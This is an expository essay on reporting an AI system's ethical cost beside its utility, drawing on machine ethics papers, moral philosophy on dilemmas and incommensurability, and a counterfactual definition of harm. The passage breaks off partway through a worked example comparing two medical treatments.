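# Reporting ethical cost beside utility in AI decisions

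## What an ethical cost is and how it differs from utility

An AI system that has to choose between actions usually gives each action a score and takes the one with the highest score. That score tends to combine how well the action does the job, how long it takes, and whom it hurts. An ethical cost is a separate figure for the harm an action does or the duties it breaks, and the system reports it beside the action's utility, which measures how useful the action is. A reviewer can then see what harm the system accepted and what it gained in return.

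There seems to be no standard proposal under this name. Anyone who wants a system that reports ethical cost beside utility has to assemble it from machine ethics (the attempt to make machines act on moral considerations), causal models of harm, methods for choosing with several goals, moral philosophy and auditing. These fields don't share a vocabulary, and the word "cost" has several meanings across them.

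### Expected utility

Utility is the better understood of the two figures. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, that is, of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals. To find the expected utility of an act, take the value of each outcome it might lead to, multiply by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

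$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the value of that outcome. Under the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome worth 5 in any weather. Without it, the walk is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

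The sizes of the numbers matter here, as well as their order. If the values are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the advice. But once someone subtracts a harm from a utility, the two must be in the same unit, so the utilities can no longer be multiplied without multiplying the harm too.

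### What one total leaves out

A delivery vehicle might have two possible routes. The fast one has a task value of 100, but it runs past a school and causes harm that the designers rate at 20. The slow one has a task value of 80 and harms nobody. If the system subtracts harm from task value, both routes score 80, and a system that keeps only the total has no basis for choosing between them. A route with a task value of 1,000 and a harm of 920 would also score 80. A parent at the school gate would not regard the fast and slow routes as equal, and neither would most managers who had to approve the choice. If they see the pairs (100, 20) and (80, 0), they can at least debate whether the extra 20 units of task value are worth 20 units of harm.

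The tie also depends on measuring task value and harm in the same unit. If we measure task value in a unit ten times smaller, the routes are worth 1,000 and 800. If we then leave the harm at 20, the fast route wins by 980 to 800, though nothing about the school or the vehicle has changed.

A recent simulation has a formula of just this kind. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), an agent searches for victims and carries them to safety, and one version of the agent, the utilitarian one, leaves its assigned task to pick up another victim when doing so raises this score:

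$$U = 100 \cdot \text{rescued} + 50 \cdot \text{carrying} - 100 \cdot \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

Leaving aside the last two terms, one rescue and one death sum to zero, the same as no rescues and no deaths. Time enters the same sum with a weight of one, so a hundred units of delay count as much as a death. This weighting is a moral judgement, though perhaps a sensible one in a simulation, and nobody who saw only the value of $U$ would know that someone had made it.

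### Three quantities that people call the cost of ethics

In its most direct sense, an ethical cost is the harm that an action does to somebody. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which describes a planner that can consult several moral theories, works through the case of a person who has lost their insulin and could steal some. In the example, a death is worth −10. Stealing has a 0.6 probability of leading to an outcome worth 0, a 0.15 probability for each of two outcomes worth −10, and a 0.1 probability for an outcome worth −20. The weighted sum is −5, an expected harm of half a death. This figure counts only deaths, so the outcome in which everyone lives adds nothing to it, even though the person has stolen something. A measure that also counted broken duties would include the theft.

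Engineers often use "ethical cost" to mean something different, the usefulness that a system loses by behaving well. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein call this the price of morality in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a robot crossing a library under two duties: keep quiet, and keep out of people's personal space. The price of morality is 12.7, or 15.2%, because the robot takes a longer path than it otherwise would. That figure measures the task performance the robot lost by not disturbing anyone, rather than any harm to the library's readers.

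A high price of morality does not necessarily mean that the moral stakes are high. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein simulated self-driving cars, and one set of rules kept the car off highways and away from busy places such as the school and the college. The price of following these same rules was about 30% on one journey, 41% on another and 94% on a third. The car with no ethical framework took the shortest route at high speed and had a price of zero on every journey, so treating the price as a measure of harm would make the most reckless car seem the most ethical.

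Moral philosophers also describe a moral remainder, a wrong or loss that persists after a justified choice and may call for an apology or repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* takes an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need. Breaking it was right, but the promise-breaker should make it up in some way to the person who was counting on it. In another of the entry's examples, an army medic amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic because the soldier will otherwise die. She will regret the pain intensely, though she has done nothing wrong. Philosophers dispute whether a remainder ever shows that the agent did wrong, but in both cases the description "best available option" omits something. In Ross's case, it omits an obligation to a particular person, whom a number alone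 in a report would not identify.

An ethical cost, reported beside utility, is the harm a decision does and any duty it breaks. The price of morality, which is the utility given up to act ethically, belongs in the utility figure. A moral remainder, the obligation left over after a duty is broken, is a reason to do something afterwards, and the system can act on it only if it has recorded whom it let down.

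### Whether the utility figure already includes the harm

Suppose the system reports a utility of 80 and an ethical cost of 20 for the fast route, where the 80 is already 100 minus the 20. A manager may well subtract the 20 again, counting the harm twice, and pick the slow route at 80 over the fast route at 60.

The same thing can happen inside a choice rule. A common form of rule subtracts from utility the ethical cost multiplied by a weight, λ, which is the amount of utility worth giving up to avoid one unit of ethical cost. If utility means task value alone, a weight of 1 gives the fast route a score of 100 − 20 = 80. If utility already counts the harm, the same weight gives 80 − 20 = 60, the same score as using task value alone with a weight of 2. In the second case, λ adds extra weight to harm that utility already counts. Designers should know when they have chosen this extra weight,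 though some may want it because a special aversion to doing harm is a respectable moral position.

Whether utility already includes moral considerations depends on what the word means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used it to mean pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists usually mean whatever the agent prefers, and the philosopher John Broome means what is objectively better. Preferences need not be selfish. If a person prefers giving to charity over an expensive dinner, their utility already includes that moral consideration. The economist Amartya Sen proposed describing each person by three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with self-interest. Under his proposal, a report of someone's utility would have to name the ranking it came from.

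Economists who model moral behaviour often deliberately put the moral term inside the utility function. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) collects several such models. In the simplest, by Steven Levitt and John List, utility is the value of the material payoff plus a moral cost or benefit $m(a)$, which depends on such things as whether anyone can observe the action and which social norms are in force. Other models multiply a measure of how appropriate society finds the action by how much the person cares about such norms. All of these models can supply two separate figures if one reads off the terms before adding them. Reporting the sum as utility and $m(a)$ beside it as the ethical cost would count the moral term twice. The same error is possible in the rescue simulation, because its score already includes deaths and hazard exposure (which may or may not be a moral matter,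 depending on who is exposed). To report deaths separately, a designer would have to take them out of the sum or state that they are still in it.

A more radical view holds that a good utility function makes a second figure unnecessary. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends utility functions for AI by arguing that any ethical system can be expressed as numerical values on possible histories of humanity, so long as its preferences are complete (it can compare any two histories) and transitive (if it prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, it prefers the first to the third). Given those conditions, this is hard to fault as a claim about ranking. But completeness is a strong condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists goods that can't be measured on a common scale among the main challenges to expected utility theory. Even when preferences are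 complete, a ranking records which option came first but not why. A reviewer can't tell from the order of the routes whether the delivery vehicle went past the school because the danger was small or because the parcels were urgent.

There is also some evidence that combining ethical cost and utility in one measure makes mistakes more likely. Svegliato and colleagues gave seven experts in planning and robotics the same moral requirements for a self-driving car, for instance that it must never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert imposed the requirements once by editing the car's reward function, its single measure of success, and once by writing a separate ethical specification. All the separate specifications produced cars that met the requirements and were as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of the edited reward functions produced cars that either broke the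 requirements or were slower than necessary. Editing the reward function took 45 minutes on average, compared with 24 for writing the specification. Seven people is a tiny sample, and the researchers were testing their own method. The experts were also imposing a limit on harm rather than reading a report of it. Still, they work with reward functions professionally and had trouble encoding moral requirements in one correctly.

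### An explicit harm term that ends up in one total

A framework for deciding how to test machine learning systems shows how a harm can be visible in a formula and disappear from the result. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, start from the observation that tests can themselves hurt people. A company that tries out a self-driving system on public roads puts other drivers at risk. Workers who label the output of adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into bad behaviour, have to look at disturbing material. The framework gives each possible test $a$ a utility:

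$$u(a) = \mathbb{E}[IG(a)] - \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[EH_j(a)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(a)]$$

$IG$ is the information gained. $EH_j$ is the ethical harm to one value $j$, such as privacy, fairness or freedom from injury, and $w_j$ is the weight of that value, which may reflect a team's priorities or a regulator's demands. The $\mathbb{E}$ means that each quantity is an average over what might happen. "Cost" here means money, labour and time, not ethical cost. The team picks the test with the highest $u$.

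In the delivery example, a road test yields information worth 100 and does 20 of harm, while a test in simulation yields 80 and does none. Both take the same resources, and they tie under the formula. With the formula, the team has to record the harm, which is an improvement over a process in which nobody mentions it, but the harm can't be recovered from the number that decides between the tests.

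Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. Two tests can have the same expected harm even if one spreads it across many people and the other concentrates it on a single group. People may also disagree about whether a test caused any harm. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 users without their knowledge to study how emotions spread. Critics considered this harmful, while defenders considered it an ordinary comparison of two designs. Forecasts can also fail. Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay offline with users before putting it on Twitter in 2016, but had to withdraw it within 24 hours.

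The framework has a double-counting problem that is not among the six Gupta and colleagues list. They allow ethical harm to include trouble after release that a test failed to predict, and information gain to include what the test reveals about such trouble. A test that misses a dangerous flaw could therefore lose points on both measures.

They also sketch alternatives to a single total. A team could rule out every test whose expected harm exceeds a threshold, or every test over budget, and choose among the rest. They prefer the sum because it uses the predicted amounts, while a threshold only records whether each amount is above or below it. Their closest parallel to a separate report is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, an American law that requires federal agencies to document the environmental effects of their proposals but still allows them to choose a more damaging option.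 Its critics complain that predictions are poor despite the documentation requirement, that little is checked afterwards, that exemptions are overused, and that the process causes long delays, including to some clean energy projects.

### The parts a working system would need

Many machine ethics techniques could help a system report ethical cost, but only some of them treat that cost as a quantity. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, noted that one framework for judging an agent's actions had no quantitative measure of how far an action was from being right. Several later designs still sort actions into permitted and forbidden. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) argues that adjusting utilities cannot be enough, because common-sense morality considers more than consequences, and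 instead uses a hierarchy of moral principles to rule out options. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) filters out actions that are likely to break a moral constraint, and *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues) represents norms as constraints in order of priority. Such a filter can report which rule an option broke, but it gives much less information about the options that pass, some of which may do much more harm than others. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) does produce a quantity, borrowed from finance, where expected shortfall is the average result in a stated worst fraction of cases. The paper tests this measure on two datasets whose features could stand for moral values, and acknowledges that medical or business data may not have such features.

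A complete system would have to measure the harm or breach, which means deciding what to compare the action with. It would have to add up harms to different people, at different probabilities and perhaps under different moral principles, or explain why it keeps them separate. It would also need a rule for choosing between options once it has both their utility and their ethical cost, and it would have to record the options, estimates, weights and rule in a decision trace. Somebody would then have to check that the trace is accurate, because a system can report numbers that had no part in its decision.

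## Whether one overall figure can express a moral loss

Several moral philosophers have argued that no single figure can express everything that matters morally about a decision, because some obligations still bind people who were right to act against them, and because some goods can't be measured on a common scale. Consequentialists have good answers to much of this. If one figure could express everything, the only reason to report ethical cost separately would be practical, such as letting a reviewer see how the figure breaks down.

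### Williams on the obligation that loses

Bernard Williams (1965), in *Ethical Consistency*, compared moral conflict with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. Suppose a woman at a party believes that the last train leaves at eleven and that the line closes at ten. Once she notices the conflict, she has a reason to doubt at least one of the beliefs, and when she learns which is false she drops it without regret. But if she wants both to stay at the party and to catch the train, learning that she can't do both gives her no reason to think either desire was a mistake, and she may still wish she had stayed after catching the train.

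Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire in this respect. He held that a person can decide correctly between two conflicting obligations and still be right to think that the one they didn't act on was real. Many philosophers had assumed that at most one of the obligations is genuine, and that the other no longer counts once the agent has worked out what to do.

Williams's example is Agamemnon, in the play by Aeschylus. The goddess Artemis holds the Greek fleet in port with adverse winds, and a priest announces that only the sacrifice of Agamemnon's daughter will release it. Agamemnon kills her. Williams allows that Agamemnon may believe he did the better thing, given his responsibilities as commander. But Williams thinks it would be glib to call him irrational for lying awake at night, and says he lies awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

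The example is awkward because many readers will think that Agamemnon had no duty to sack Troy or obey Artemis, so he faced no conflict and simply murdered his daughter. Williams expected this sort of objection and replied that tragic situations can arise without irrational gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more modern case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940 wants to join the Free French and fight, but his mother lives with him and he is her one consolation. Whether he fights or stays with her, he is likely to feel remorse about not doing the other.

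Williams and later Ruth Marcus built an argument on such feelings. The student will feel remorse whether he leaves or stays, and in both cases the remorse is appropriate. Remorse is appropriate only when a person has done something wrong, so the student does wrong whatever he does.

That is a strong conclusion, and a weaker one is enough to justify reporting a separate ethical cost. We might say only that the mother still has a claim on her son after he leaves, so that he owes her an explanation, or letters, or money. This leaves open whether he acted wrongly. Several objections to Williams defeat only the strong conclusion.

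### Nussbaum's tragic question

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2000) separates two questions about a choice. The first, which she calls the obvious question, is what to do. The second, the tragic question, is whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Every choice raises the obvious question, but only some raise the tragic one.

A hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. An analyst can compare the patients' chances of survival and recommend treating the one with the better chance. That answers the obvious question of what the hospital should do, but not the tragic question of whether it wrongs the other patient. If every patient is entitled to basic care, the hospital wrongs the one it doesn't treat.

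Nussbaum argues that even when a doctor can't do any better, facing the tragic question helps us think about how to design a society in which people face such choices less often, or not at all. In the hospital, it should lead somebody to ask why there was only one ventilator. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question, but an analyst who stops there may never notice that the situation was tragic.

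Nussbaum also thinks some losses differ in kind from others. If justice entitles people to health care or bodily safety, then a person who has to go without them suffers an injustice as well as a great loss. If two patients lose the same number of years of life, one through bad luck and the other because a hospital failed to provide the care it owed, only the second has a complaint against anybody.

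Nussbaum's purpose gives the second question a use that doesn't depend on how the doctor or anyone else feels afterwards. Williams's argument starts from remorse, so it is open to doubts about what remorse proves.

### The case for a single total

A consequentialist, someone who judges actions by the value of what they bring about, can accept that all these losses are real and still see no need for a second figure. If a broken promise is bad, a good utility function will give an outcome that contains one a lower value than an otherwise identical outcome without it. The same goes for the mother's loneliness, or for the unfairness of a burden that falls on one person. Whatever loss critics name, the consequentialist will ask how much it matters and include it in the total. The best option is then the one with the highest total, and that total leaves out nothing of moral importance.

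On this view, bad feelings after the right choice are a matter of psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes regret from remorse and guilt, which include a belief that one has done wrong. People can reasonably regret a fire at a neighbour's house though they had no part in it, and the army medic feels regret about the amputation too. Perhaps Sartre's student should feel the same. Anyone who insists that he should feel remorse assumes that he did wrong, which is the point in dispute.

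Guilt can also be natural where there is clearly no fault. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Bill is driving carefully through a village when Johnny, a seven-year-old on a sled, skids under his car and dies. Bill had the right of way and could not have seen him. He feels guilty anyway, and most of us would find it strange if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about, though he would be correct. Many moral psychologists regard such emotions as automatic responses, which probably evolved because they reinforce conduct that promotes social harmony. If so, people will tend to feel them whenever they break what is normally a moral rule, even when they were right to break it. A consequentialist can even welcome this, because people who feel bad about breaking promises probably break fewer of them. It would also be hard to raise a child to feel guilty about breaking promises except when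 breaking one was for the best.

Opponents of Williams can also deal with cases in which the same duty supports each of two conflicting choices. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. Her duty to one child doesn't override her duty to the other, because the two duties are the same. But if a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, few of us think that the swimmer does wrong by saving either one. On this account, Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, and she can fulfil it.

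There is a logical objection too. Write $O(J)$ for the claim that Sartre's student ought to join the Free French, and $O(S)$ for the claim that he ought to stay with his mother. A genuine dilemma needs both to be true while he cannot do both. Two plausible principles turn this into a contradiction:

1. If a person ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both, so $O(J \wedge S)$. Philosophers call this agglomeration.
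2. If a person ought to do something, they can do it, so the student can do both $J$ and $S$.

But he can't. So one of the principles is false, or the student does not really have both obligations.

Consequentialists have a reply to Nussbaum as well. With one ventilator the hospital can save only one patient, but with two it could save both. A consequentialist can weigh the extra life against the price of another ventilator without deciding whether the hospital wronged the patient who died. The utility function already contains the reason for reform, as long as somebody thinks to evaluate the world with two ventilators.

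### What survives these objections

Williams was prepared to give up agglomeration, so that a person might have a duty to do each of two things without having a duty to do both when that is impossible. Other supporters of dilemmas reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a different argument as more troublesome for supporters of dilemmas. If the student ought to join, and joining means not staying, then it seems he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, so staying is both obligatory and forbidden.

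Supporters of dilemmas usually answer by denying that a person ought to do whatever their duty necessarily involves. There is some independent reason to doubt that principle, because a passer-by ought to help an injured man, and helping him requires that he be injured, but nobody ought to be injured. Even so, the principle is hard to give up, and the logical case against genuine dilemmas seems fairly strong. But that case doesn't show that the student's mother has no further claim on him.

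The objections based on emotion don't refute that claim either. Ross's promise-breaker did no wrong and still has something to make up for. The encyclopedia adds a case with no moral conflict. A coach rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team, and it is basic decency for the coach to encourage Belinda and give her some tips. These are actions, and a coach who feels nothing about Belinda still has a reason to take them. A consequentialist can agree, since encouraging Belinda has good effects, and so has a use for a record of who lost out.

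Williams's defenders can also reply that a ranking doesn't show how bad the options are. One chooser might have options worth 5 and 4, while another has options worth −995 and −996. Both should take the first option, by a margin of 1, though the second chooser may be in a catastrophe. Sophie's choice and a choice between two identical tins of soup also look the same in a ranking, because in each case the two options tie.

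A score of −995 is much worse than 5, but the scale in modern preference-based utility theory has no natural zero, so a negative score doesn't by itself mean that anything bad has happened. A consequentialist can fix a zero, for instance at a state in which nobody suffers a serious loss, and then treat a negative best score as a warning. Bentham, who measured pleasure and pain, already had a zero. Fixing a zero is a reasonable repair, and it adds information that isn't needed to pick the best option.

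A single total also can't easily represent what Lisa Tessman calls non-negotiable moral requirements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her work, some other good can make up for violating an ordinary requirement, but violating a non-negotiable one imposes a cost that no one should have to bear and that no benefit counterbalances. If non-negotiable requirements can conflict, as Tessman argues, some agents will fail morally whatever they do. In a sum, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty for a violation. With an infinite penalty, every option with even a tiny chance of a violation has an expected utility of minus infinity, and since most real options carry some such chance, they would nearly all tie. A consequentialist may reply that no requirement is non-negotiable in this sense, and Sophie's case doesn't settle the matter, because she can save one child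 only by giving up another.

Several philosophers have raised other objections to Williams's claims about regret. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Someone who turns down a cheap coat for a warmer one had a reason to buy the cheap coat, but has no cause to regret not buying it. The natural reply is that the mother, unlike the coat, has a claim on someone. But this reply uses the claim to justify the regret, so the regret can no longer serve as evidence for the claim.

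Williams cared about the emotions partly because he thought they bear on whether a person is admirable. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation on dilemmas and emotion, uses the same standard but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a truly admirable agent would not have painful feelings such as guilt. It rejects three common defences of these feelings: that they display our commitment to the values we could not act on, that they are an understandable by-product of a healthy moral education, and that they connect us to the wrongness of what we did.

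Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, declines to say whether genuine dilemmas exist. He compares moral deliberation with science as Kant understood it, in which researchers work on the assumption that knowledge forms a unity, though they can't prove it. People deliberate to reach a verdict, so they have to proceed as though every apparent dilemma has a solution. A dilemma that seems to have none frustrates this aim, and Cholbi thinks the frustration helps to explain why people reproach themselves afterwards. A critic could ask why, on this view, the student would reproach himself about his mother and not about his reasoning. But the view is a sensible policy for deliberation, because someone who decides too early that every option is wrong may stop looking for one that isn't.

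On balance, the arguments from remorse do not show that people sometimes do wrong whatever they choose. The case for recording who lost out and what they lost is much stronger, and a consequentialist can accept most of it.

### Comparing without a common scale

Values are incommensurable when no common scale can measure them, but this doesn't mean that nobody can compare them. Ruth Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, gives the example of choosing between careers in deep-sea diving and selling car insurance. Diving is more exciting and insurance pays more reliably. A person can judge that diving is better all things considered without knowing how many units of excitement would make up for a pound of salary. In the same way, most of us can see that saving a life is worth breaking a trivial promise, though we'd struggle to state an exchange rate.

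If every comparison went like this, a system could rank its options and attach numbers to the ranking. This is difficult when neither option seems better and yet they don't seem equal. One of Chang's examples compares an afternoon at a museum ($M$) with an afternoon hiking in the woods ($H$). $M^+$ is the museum afternoon with a free cup of coffee. The small-improvement argument runs as follows.

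1. $M$ is not better than $H$, and $H$ is not better than $M$.
2. $M^+$ is better than $M$, because the coffee is a small improvement.
3. $M^+$ is still not better than $H$. A cup of coffee doesn't settle the matter.
4. If $M$ and $H$ were equally good, anything better than $M$ would also be better than $H$, so $M^+$ would be better than $H$.
5. Therefore $M$ and $H$ are not equally good.

So it seems that the museum is neither better than the hike, nor worse, nor equally good. The test in step 3 is also useful in ordinary life. If two jobs were equally good, an extra ten pounds a year would be enough to decide between them, but it isn't enough for most people facing a hard choice of career.

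Giving each option a single number cannot reproduce this pattern. If the museum and the hike both score 50, the museum with coffee scores slightly more than 50 and ranks above the hike. If the museum and the hike have different scores, one ranks above the other even without the coffee.

Pairs of numbers can reproduce this pattern. Suppose we score each afternoon for indoor pleasures and for exercise, so that the museum gets (8, 2) and the hike gets (1, 9). Adding coffee raises the museum's score to (8.5, 2). If one option beats another only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, then the museum with coffee beats the museum without it, but neither beats the hike. This is a fairly direct argument for keeping the scores separate when improving one option doesn't settle the choice.

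### On a par, or only unclear

Chang explains such cases by saying that the options are "on a par". *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) argues that this is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Things on a par are comparable, so a person choosing between them isn't simply stuck. In a later paper, Chang describes most of her case as proceeding by elimination. She has to show that the hard cases aren't cases of ignorance, vagueness or incomparability.

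The ignorance explanation is that one of the three ordinary relations holds and we don't know which. Perhaps the hike is slightly better and we can't tell. This would undermine steps 1 and 3 of the argument, because they rely on our judgments about the options, which might be mistaken. The explanation seems implausible when the chooser has often done both things and has nothing left to learn about them. It is much harder to rule out in moral cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if an agent in a dilemma doesn't know which of two conflicting obligations prevails, it doesn't follow that neither does. Sartre's student might be unsure how much use he would be to the army, and some people think that if he knew, he would know what to do. He might also be unsure which moral theory is correct.

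Vagueness is probably the strongest rival. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and no further fact about their hair would settle it. It may likewise be indeterminate whether the museum is better than the hike. The coffee would then make no visible difference because the boundary of "better than" is blurred, just as one extra hair makes no visible difference to a borderline bald man. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, a point she credits to a critic.

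Chang's answer depends on what happens when someone settles the case by stipulation. If we stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, no further question remains. But if we stipulate that the hike counts as better than the museum, she thinks a substantive question about how they compare is still open. She calls this a resolutional remainder, which is unrelated to the moral remainder in Williams. Her argument will not persuade people who don't share the sense that a question is still open, and it is hard to see what further evidence either side could produce.

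Chang also has to show that the options are comparable at all, and for this she uses a chaining argument. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so the two are comparable. We can imagine a series of painters, each very slightly better than the last, leading from the bad painter up to Michelangelo. Surely such a small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If no step does, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, and since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must be on a par.

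But an argument of this form can also prove that one grain of sand is a heap. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then there is still a heap when only one grain is left. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument relies on vagueness in the phrase "is comparable with" in much the same way, and poses a dilemma. If the phrase is vague, the chaining argument resembles the heap argument. If it is precise, an opponent can say that comparability stops at some exact point in the chain, and that the premise about tiny improvements is false there. *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that the chaining argument may also beg the question, because somebody who already thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable has little reason to grant that every small step preserves comparability.

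So the fourth relation is in some doubt. The small-improvement argument gives good reason to think that hard choices aren't ties, but much weaker reason to prefer parity to the rival explanations.

Chang argues that ranges, such as "between 40 and 60", are incompatible with parity, and gives a mathematical proof. The difficulty appears if we suppose that one option is better than another only when its whole range lies above the other's. Coffee improves the museum, so the bottom of the range for $M^+$ lies above the top of the range for $M$. Since $M^+$ isn't better than the hike, the top of the hike's range must be at least as high as the bottom of $M^+$, and therefore above all of $M$. If a good view then improves the hike slightly, the whole range for the improved hike lies above the old one, and so above all of $M$. The view has settled the choice in favour of the hike, although a small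 improvement to the hike should have been no more decisive than coffee at the museum.

### What each view implies for a report

A consequentialist with a trustworthy utility function can report one number. A second number would break down the first, which is still useful if people sometimes get the weights wrong. The consequentialist should also record anyone who is owed an apology or help, because acting on that record would do good.

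On Williams's view, a report needs at least two entries, and the second needs words as well as a number. The student couldn't tell from "Ethical cost: 20" that he should write to his mother. A useful entry would name the obligation he did not meet and the person he owed it to. Such an entry relies only on the weaker conclusion, that a claim can survive a justified decision, so the report can include it without saying that he did wrong.

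Nussbaum's question calls for a further statement, about the whole set of options. Suppose two decision-makers each choose an action with a utility of 100 and an ethical cost of 50, in each case a serious wrong. The first had one alternative, with a utility of 90 and an ethical cost of 55. The second had one with a utility of 90 and no ethical cost. Their reports would contain the same two numbers, although the second could have avoided the wrong by giving up 10 units of utility and the first could not have avoided a serious wrong at all. Only the first report should add that no option was free of wrong. One way to detect this is to check whether the lowest ethical cost among the options is above some threshold:

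$$\min_{a} C(a) > \tau$$

Here $C(a)$ is the ethical cost of action $a$ and $\tau$ is the level at which a wrong counts as serious. The threshold only crudely captures what Nussbaum has in mind, because a person can suffer an injustice without suffering much harm. It also covers only the options that someone thought of, so by Cholbi's advice "we found no option free of serious wrong" is safer than "there was none". People who deny that genuine dilemmas exist can't accept even the safer wording, but they could accept "every option we found leaves someone with a serious loss". That would serve Nussbaum's purpose nearly as well, since it gives a hospital manager the same reason to buy a ventilator.

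The reason hard choices are hard affects whether a report should combine utility and ethical cost into one number. If the only reason is ignorance, a correct overall number exists, and the report should give an estimate and state that it may be wrong. If the reason is vagueness, the report can state that the ranking depends on how someone makes a vague standard precise. If the options are on a par or incomparable, one number per option misdescribes them, and the report should give utility and ethical cost separately and state that neither option is better overall. A decision-maker would then need a choice rule that doesn't rely on a common scale.

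People can apply the small-improvement test without first settling the philosophical question. If a trivial gain in utility would be enough to decide between two options, they are close to a tie and a single number will do little damage. If it wouldn't, utility and ethical cost should be reported separately. The same test applies to the different harms and wrongs within ethical cost. A broken promise and a bruised arm may be no easier to compare than a museum and a hike, so a single figure for ethical cost can hide the kind of conflict that reporting it separately was meant to reveal.

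## Measuring harm against a baseline

A patient may leave hospital in pain even though the surgeon did them no harm, because the pain would have been worse without the operation. So a measure of harm needs a baseline to compare the patient's condition with. On the counterfactual comparative account, probably the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

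Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare what the agent did with a baseline, which does not have to be inaction. For a new drug the natural baseline may be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it may be what standard clinical practice requires.

### From the definition to a number

The formula relies on a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each thing depends on its causes, including background factors such as a patient's genes. Given those factors, the equations yield an outcome for every possible action, including the ones nobody took. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$ and the outcome is $y$. The harm, compared with the baseline action $\bar a$, is

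$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome the baseline might have led to, $P$ is its probability given what actually happened, and $U$ is the utility of the person affected. Because of the "max", harm includes only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the baseline. The benefit, $b$, uses the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To forecast the harm of an action, the agent averages $h$ over the possible outcomes.

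Richens and colleagues prove that these two quantities account for the whole difference in expected utility between an action and its baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a]$$

To prove the theorem, let $D$ be one patient's utility under the action minus their utility under the baseline. If $D$ is positive, the benefit is $D$ and the harm is zero. If $D$ is negative, the benefit is zero and the harm is $-D$. Benefit minus harm is $D$ in both cases, and averaging over patients gives the theorem.

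It follows that an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent when benefit and harm rise by the same amount.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

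The causal model has three independent background factors. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, but treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, including the robust ones, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

| Share of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
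|---|---|---|
| recover with or without it | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| recover only because of it (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| die only because of it (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| die with or without it | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, because each raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

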